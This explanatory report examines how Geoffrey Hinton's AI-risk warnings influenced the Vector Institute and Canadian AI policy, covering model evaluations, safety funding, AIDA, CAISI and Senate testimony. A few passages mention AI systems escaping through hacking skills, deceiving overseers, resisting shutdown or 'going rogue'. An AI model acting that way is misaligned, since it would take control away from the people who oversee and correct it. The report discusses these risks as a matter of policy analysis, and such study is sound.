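Closed models, which only their developers can inspect, generally did better than open ones, which anyone can download, though DeepSeek-R1 was competitive on most tests. o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the strongest agents and also refused harmful requests more often than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All 11 models struggled with open-ended reasoning and planning.

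The attack on Hugging Face fifteen months later showed that this last finding was already out of date. Victor Zhong, a Vector faculty member who developed one of the benchmarks, had warned when the study came out that evaluations "can get outdated quickly".

The study was still useful, because AI companies otherwise mostly evaluate their own products. Vector published its code and results so anyone could check them. It also worked with Google DeepMind to release and validate a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and with the British government's AI Security Institute on Inspect Evals, a free collection of safety tests.

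The study addressed Hinton's warnings about misuse better than those about loss of control. AgentHarm covers harmful requests from people. The hacking exercises are relevant to both dangers, since an AI system might need the same skills to escape. Vector did not describe any test of whether a model would deceive the people overseeing it or resist being shut down.

The study also supported Vector's work with companies. In the Vector Institute's (2025) press release, Deval Pandya, then head of AI engineering, said such evaluations would "foster trust in AI", and he promoted the facilities where Vector's industry partners can test models on their business problems. Vector advised organisations to weigh the transparency of open models against the better performance of some closed ones. Hinton is much more hostile to open models and has called for a ban on them. The Logic illustrated its story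 about this with a photograph of him at a Vector podium, so Vector has hosted him as a speaker at least once.

### Researchers in the federal programme

In the year to March 2026, nine members of Vector's community joined the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal body. Five are professors, including Hadfield and McIlraith, and four are postdoctoral fellows. The year before, Vector faculty member Nicolas Papernot became the programme's co-director, and Clune and David Duvenaud joined a federal advisory group on safe AI. CIFAR's *Building safer AI with advanced evaluation methods* (2025) reports that Zhong and his Vector colleague Wenhu Chen are developing safety tests.

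Nine is a tiny share of Vector's researchers, but the figure understates the institute's safety work because it leaves out Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, who both work on AI safety.

### Growth, adoption and an untraceable safety budget

In their opening letters to the 2025-26 annual report, the leaders of the Vector Institute wrote about investment in AI and its adoption, and did not discuss the dangers that Hinton warns of. Clark wrote that investment in Ontario's AI companies had risen by 50% to C$3.9 billion, and asked "whether we'll move fast enough" for Canada to stay a leader. Glenda Crisp, the chief executive, wrote that AI had already added C$100 billion to the Canadian economy, and that Vector's "defining challenge" was to help smaller businesses adopt AI ethically and fairly.

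Clark wanted Canada to develop talent, computing power and data faster, not to race to build superintelligence. That is compatible with strict limits on the most powerful models, but Hinton seems very unlikely to have chosen speed as his theme.

Vector turns to safety later, in a short passage headed "Building safer AI", which lists the nine CAISI researchers and calls safe AI "what makes innovation trustworthy". It also describes HumaniBench, a test of fairness, empathy and ethical reasoning that Vector's engineers built, which found biases in nearly all leading models. Elsewhere Vector celebrates Clune's "AI scientist", a system that comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes papers on its own. Clune has also warned about AI while working to advance it, and co-wrote the *Science* paper on extreme risks.

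The 2025-26 report has no financial statements. The Vector Institute's accounts for the year before show spending of C$42.7 million, with no separate line for safety:

| Spending, year to 31 March 2025 | C$ million |
|---|---|
| Research operations and academic partnerships | 12.6 |
| Technology adoption (industry and health) | 7.0 |
| Business acceleration (AI engineering and technology) | 8.5 |
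| National computing programme | 5.4 |
| General and administration | 4.3 |
| Thought leadership | 2.9 |
| Other, mainly amortisation | 2.0 |

Adoption and business acceleration together took 36% of the total. Business acceleration includes the costs of the AI engineering team, whose engineers ran the 2025 evaluation, so not all of that money went to promoting AI. Research operations or university budgets presumably cover much of the faculty's safety research. The accounts therefore don't show how much Vector spends on safety, or whether the amount has grown since 2023.

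### The Hinton Lectures

The Hinton Lectures, the main public event in Toronto about Hinton's warnings, take place outside Vector. Hinton hosts them, and they are a project of the AI Safety Foundation, which he co-founded, and the Global Risk Institute, which studies risks to the financial sector. The November 2026 lecturer was Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center and a former technical director of the US AI Safety Institute.

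Over three evenings, Christiano spoke about whether current methods make AI behave as intended, how people can stay in control of AI that speeds up its own development, and how governments could manage the risks. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* names the insurer Manulife and the telecoms company TELUS as its other partners, but not Vector.

Individual Vector researchers did take part. Colin Raffel, a Vector faculty member who also works at Hugging Face, joined the panel on the first night, and Grosse sits on the committee that nominates the lecturers. The foundation identified both by their other positions, not their Vector ones. TELUS also sponsors Vector, so the absence of Vector's name doesn't indicate a quarrel. The absence does mean that Hinton's most prominent local platform for discussing loss of control doesn't depend on an institute whose funders want more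 companies to use AI.

### Is Hinton still the advisor?

Hinton was probably still the Vector Institute's chief scientific advisor in December 2026, but the institute does not appear to have confirmed this recently. It called him that in its 2024-25 annual report, when it celebrated his Nobel Prize, but did not name him in its 2025-26 report.

On 1 December 2026 the Vector Institute's staff page did not list him among its employees either, but that proves little because he is a volunteer. Vector's list of announcements, which runs to October 2026, includes no notice that he has left, and it would be strange for an institute not to announce a Nobel laureate's departure.

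### Did the warnings change Vector?

Vector arguably just absorbed Hinton's warnings into its existing mission. Within two days it was citing them in support of work it already did. Its principles came partly from an earlier project, and Ontario's money still went to AI adoption. An institute can describe almost any programme as "responsible", so Vector could agree with Hinton in public without giving anything up.

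In Vector's defence, it could not meet most of Hinton's demands. It does not build the most powerful models, so it cannot decide when to stop scaling them up, and it cannot pass laws. A research institute can test models, publish the results, train safety researchers and lend its experts to governments, and Vector has done all of these. The 2025 evaluation is the best evidence that Vector acted, because the work began after Hinton's warnings and other people can use it. However, nothing shows that the warnings prompted the work.

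This defence is convincing on scaling and regulation but weaker on resources. Hinton wanted safety to get as much effort as capability, and Vector partly sets its own research priorities, even though many of its grants come with conditions. If it published the share of its research spending that goes to safety, outsiders could see how far it had moved towards that goal.

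## Have Hinton's warnings shaped Canadian AI policy?

Much of what Hinton asked for in 2023 required government action. Since then the Canadian government has founded an AI safety institute, and its AI minister has begun to talk about AI that "goes rogue". But its only general AI bill died in Parliament, and it has put far more money into computing power and AI companies than into safety.

The best evidence of Hinton's influence would be something he did himself, such as testifying, signing a letter or advising a minister. It is weaker evidence if officials cite him or the dangers he describes, because other people were warning of the same things. Timing alone proves very little, since officials may have been preparing a policy for years before they announced it. By these standards, Hinton can claim little direct credit for the main federal steps:

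| Step | Date | Hinton's known part | Overlap with his warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA introduced | June 2022 | Withdrew from a letter backing it | Some misuse |
| Voluntary code for generative AI | September 2023 | None | Some misuse |
| Safety institute funded, then launched | April and November 2024 | None | Research on advanced AI |
| AIDA lapses | January 2025 | None | None |
| First AI minister appointed | May 2025 | None | None |
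| C$925.6 million for computing | November 2025 | None | None |
| National AI strategy | June 2026 | Too busy to be consulted | More money for the safety institute |

### The bill that came first

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) can't have been a response to Hinton's resignation. François-Philippe Champagne, then innovation minister, introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. MPs sent the bill to committee on 24 April 2023, a week before the *New York Times* published its interview with Hinton.

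AIDA would have required those responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to assess and reduce its risks and publish information about it, or face penalties, according to the Vector Institute's *Bill C-27 is a call to action* (2023). The government left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. The Logic's *Yoshua Bengio says proposed federal AI law stalling is unfortunate* explains that the government eventually proposed to cover general-purpose systems too, such as those behind ChatGPT.

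The bill's original text defined "harm" as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. This power might have covered a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to commit suicide, or one that helped fraudsters. It would have addressed loss of control only indirectly, where a particular system already looked dangerous. The bill also exempted AI under the control of the defence minister, so it would not have applied to Canadian military weapons.

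Hinton came close to endorsing AIDA. In April 2023 Mila, the Montreal institute, circulated a letter urging MPs to pass the bill before the summer. A Mila executive wrote in an email that the signatories included Hinton, and listed him by his Vector title. Hemmadi (2023) reports in *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa’s proposed AI law* that his name was missing from the published letter and that a Mila spokesperson said he had withdrawn. Hemmadi gives no reason. Hinton may have withdrawn because he still worked for Google, or because he disliked the bill. He does not appear to have testified before or written to the House of Commons committee that studied the bill.

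Bengio, Mila's scientific director, did sign. At the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2024) hearing on 5 February, other experts wanted the government to withdraw AIDA and start again. Bengio told the MPs that "an imperfect law with regulations to be adopted later is better than no law", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Pass Canadian AI law as soon as possible, expert tells Parliament*. He wanted some rules to apply as soon as the bill became law, rather than about two years later.

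Executives complained that AIDA was too vague, but some critics wanted stronger rules. Digital rights groups thought the bill was too narrow, and Teresa Scassa, a law professor who sat on Champagne's AI advisory council, told Hemmadi that Canada needed a more robust one. She also objected to making the minister who promoted the AI industry responsible for policing it.

Bill C-27 was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, and it lapsed along with other unfinished bills. MPs never voted AIDA down, so its failure is little evidence of what they thought of the risks.

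### A voluntary code and a safety institute

In September 2023, while the bill was in committee, Champagne launched a voluntary code for companies working on advanced generative AI. Signatories made commitments on accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness. The government could not fine anyone for breaking them.

A week later, Hinton told an audience in Toronto, "I am quite optimistic that people are listening", according to CP24's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says the world is heeding warnings* (2023). He was talking about the general reaction to months of warnings about AI, and only the dates seem to connect him to the code.

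The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) comes closer to what Hinton wanted. In its April 2024 budget, the government promised C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing power and C$50 million for the institute, which opened that November. In May, Hinton and his co-authors called for each country to create an expert institution that could enforce safety standards, in a *Science* paper about extreme risks. The budget came out a month before the paper, so the paper can't have prompted it. Canada was more likely following Britain and the United States, which had announced safety institutes in November 2023.

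CAISI also has much less power than the institution Hinton and his colleagues recommended. It can study and test AI models but can't stop a company from releasing one. Its C$50 million was about 2% of the budget's AI funding, although safety researchers may also use some of the new computing power. Hinton had asked for safety to get resources comparable to those for development.

### What Hinton told senators

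Mark Carney replaced Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025, and in May he made Evan Solomon, a former journalist, Canada's first AI minister. By then, warnings about AI had largely faded from the headlines, and Canada was one of several countries focusing more on AI's economic benefits, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). The budget that November included C$925.6 million over five years for public computing infrastructure. Hinton's influence is hard to see in any of these developments.

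His clearest direct intervention came the following year, when he testified to the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology (2026) on 26 February. He appeared as an individual and a University of Toronto professor, not as a representative of Vector. He wanted Canada to make companies test chatbots thoroughly before release and report the results. He wanted the tests to show, for example, whether a chatbot encourages children to commit suicide and how easily a user could trick it into explaining how to make a bomb.

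Hinton also asked for much more public money for research on how to live with AI that is smarter than people. He did not name a sum, but praised Britain for spending roughly £100 million on a safety research group. He said Canada could distinguish itself in safety research because it already had the world-leading researchers David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse. Grosse had first encouraged him to take an interest in safety.

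Hinton argued that even a medium-sized country could influence American companies, because they want to sell the same chatbot everywhere. If Canada, Europe and South Korea all insisted on testing, the United States might have to regulate too. That seems plausible for a group that size, but Canada alone would have much less leverage. He also criticised European AI law for exempting military uses, which AIDA would have exempted too.

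He was more cautious on other points. He told the senators he was "a complete amateur at policy" and did not believe in slowing AI down, though in September he would back a call to do so. When a senator raised the recent shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and an AI company's failure to alert anyone about the killer, Hinton partly defended the company, guessing that thousands of other users had equally frightening profiles.

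When asked whether the government had consulted him on its coming AI strategy, Hinton said, "I wasn't really consulted." He took the blame, saying that officials had given him opportunities but he had been too busy to take them. He therefore cannot have had much direct influence on the strategy.

### What the senators did with it

The committee tabled its interim report, *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity* (2026), on 18 June. The senators recommended a comprehensive AI law with "rigorous, risk-based, pre-deployment testing" and an independent regulator to enforce it. They quoted Hinton's warnings about viruses, autonomous weapons and loss of control, and listed the threat from superintelligence among the subjects they wanted to study next.

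The Senate committee's recommendation on testing is the best evidence that Hinton has influenced anyone in Parliament. He testified, the senators quoted him, and they recommended something very close to what he had asked for. But they also heard from other witnesses, including Bengio and Duvenaud, among 29 in total, and received 28 written submissions, so they might well have recommended testing even without his testimony. They also quoted him on the benefits of AI, including his statement that it would make almost any industry more efficient. The government doesn't have to follow the recommendation, and the committee noted that Canada still had no comprehensive AI law in force.

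The government developed its strategy, *AI for All*, separately from the senators' report and published it two weeks earlier, on 4 June. In it, the government gave CAISI another C$50 million, promised to work with other countries on safe AI, and made commitments on jobs and priority industries.

On 10 June the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would give chatbot services new duties to keep users away from harmful content. The bill overlaps with Hinton's concern about chatbots and suicide, but other explanations for it are more likely. The previous government had already proposed an online harms bill, and the senators wrote that the Tumbler Ridge shooting had renewed interest in AI legislation. They also noted that C-34 is not a general AI law.

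### What Vector told Parliament

In January 2023, the Vector Institute published an article on the concerns that participants in its Managing AI Risk project had about AIDA. Many feared that the government would fine companies without clearly explaining the rules, and some thought this would hurt small firms most. One sponsor suggested copying the definition of an AI system used by the OECD and in the EU's AI law. Some participants wanted to separate AIDA from the privacy laws so that the privacy laws could pass first.

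These were the participants' views. Vector does not appear to have sent MPs a formal brief, but two of its faculty members took part as individuals. Gillian Hadfield told MPs they should enact AIDA as soon as possible (Hadfield (2023), in *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*), and Nicolas Papernot testified at a hearing transcribed on openparliament.ca.

Alan Veerman, Vector's chief operations and finance officer, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2026) on 13 April that Bill C-27 had outlined penalties without defining the exact rules. He said that few of Vector's business partners strongly opposed regulation and that "they just want clear rules". He also warned against Canadian standards that did not fit with any other country's.

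Glenda Crisp, Vector's chief executive, appeared before the same Senate committee on 25 March, a month after Hinton. When a senator brought up the fears that Hinton and Bengio had described, Crisp called them "legitimate concerns" and mentioned Vector's safety researchers. But she thought "the bigger risk for Canada at this point" was being left behind. When asked which guardrails she would recommend, she chose data privacy and data rights. She wanted the national strategy to provide more money for research chairs and for helping smaller businesses adopt AI.

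Crisp said that AI needed oversight and that companies should be accountable for what their systems do. But she did not ask for mandatory testing before release or for more research on loss of control, which were Hinton's two main requests.

Hinton and Vector agree that Canada is too small to set global standards by itself. Hinton wants Canada and its allies to push American companies towards stricter testing, while Veerman wants Canadian rules to be compatible with others, such as those of the OECD, the EU or the US. That would make business easier, but matching the US could leave Canada with very weak rules.

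They also see the shortage of computing power differently. Crisp said that the C$2 billion promised in 2024 was arriving two years late and that researchers would leave if it did not come faster. Hinton said that one of his students had left Vector, where he could have 100 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, for a job with Elon Musk, where he could have 100,000. Hinton concluded that Canada could not compete at that scale however hard it tried.

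### Hinton and Bengio

Bengio has had a much more formal role in Canadian policy than Hinton. He co-chaired the innovation minister's AI advisory council and testified on AIDA, and the government is now paying for his safety research. Hinton seems content with this division of labour. When senators asked him about international forums, he said that Bengio "will be able to answer this much better than me" and that he had mainly focused on teaching the public about AI. He compared AI to climate change, where energy companies got what they wanted from governments until the public understood the problem and put pressure on politicians. Influence through public opinion leaves few traces in official documents, so Hinton may have had more effect than the documents show. But his effect is hard to separate from that of Bengio's warnings or the AI hacks of 2026.

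### The safety debate of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and resigned from Anthropic. Solomon replied the next day that such warnings were not new and that regulatory and technical solutions existed, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). He pointed to the government's privacy legislation, a planned regulator and Bengio's work.

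A week later, at a conference in Montreal, Solomon called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". Asked whether AI posed an existential risk, he said only, "We take all the risks seriously." He also announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, a non-profit where Bengio is trying to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada's share is C$150 million, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

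In Vancouver on 10 November, Solomon called the "alignment problem" a real concern and described it as AI that people expect to do one thing but that "goes rogue and does something else" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*). This is very close to what Hinton means by loss of control, and Solomon acknowledged it more clearly than he had in September, although the scientist he named was Bengio.

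Carney had been talking to other leaders about a "technology stability board". He wanted to model it on the Financial Stability Board, through which governments and central banks coordinate financial regulation. Jäger reports that countries would use the new board to work together on testing and releasing models and reporting incidents. Canada also joined a statement by 20 countries at the United Nations calling for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected regulation (The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026)).

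Carney's board resembles the international standards body that Hinton and other scientists called for on 13 October, but Carney proposed the board a month earlier. The Financial Stability Board cannot legally bind its members, so a technology board built the same way would depend on governments choosing to comply. Hinton does not appear to have commented on Carney's idea or on Solomon's response to the September debate.

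In October the government announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company in which Hinton has also invested. That is more than six times the C$250 million it has promised to CAISI and LawZero combined. On the Montreal panel with Solomon in September, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, complained about people who "throw out numbers", such as a 10% chance of extinction, on the basis of a "gut vibe check". Hinton is the best-known person to have given such a number, though he concedes that it is a guess.

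When Hinton called for strict chatbot testing in February, he told the senators that "my friends who have a company that produces chatbots" would not like him for saying it. He almost certainly meant Cohere.

### Adoption or binding rules

Solomon's main argument for promoting AI adoption is fairness. In an interview, *Minister Evan Solomon on why Ottawa wants Canadians to adopt AI* (Nichols, 2026), he compared AI to broadband and said the government should stop the benefits from going only to early adopters. He also wants Canada to have "sovereign control" of AI so that it depends less on foreign suppliers. Only 12.2% of Canadian firms were using AI in 2025, according to Statistics Canada figures that the Senate committee cites.

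Crisp also told senators that AI would create 170 million jobs worldwide and displace 92 million, and that Canada would be on the losing side if it did not adopt AI quickly. Her figures came from a World Economic Forum forecast that also covers other causes, such as ageing populations and the move to green energy, so they are weak evidence for what AI alone will do.

On safety, Solomon says Canada already regulates many uses of AI. For instance, a company can't release an AI medical device without approval. He is right, but approving medical devices doesn't control the most powerful general-purpose models, and he admits the regulatory position on those is less certain.

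Supporters of binding rules think companies will not do enough by themselves. Hinton has said that only government regulation can force them to do more safety research. The senators add that most Canadian laws relevant to AI predate the digital era. They want a new law to follow the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action when the harm could be serious or irreversible. The principle suits Hinton's case because nobody can calculate the odds of losing control of AI.

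Companies still have a good point about vague rules. A government can write a clear test for whether a chatbot encourages suicide, but nobody yet knows what test would prove that a superintelligent system was safe. The senators also dispute that Canada has to choose between regulating AI and adopting it, because they think stronger rules could make Canadians trust AI more and therefore use it more. That is plausible for rules on privacy or chatbot safety, but those rules would not make superintelligence easier to control.

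Canada could require testing of any chatbot sold in the country, including Cohere's, but it cannot stop an American or Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous model in its own country. Canada would need an international agreement to do that, and it would have to persuade the countries that build the most powerful models to join.
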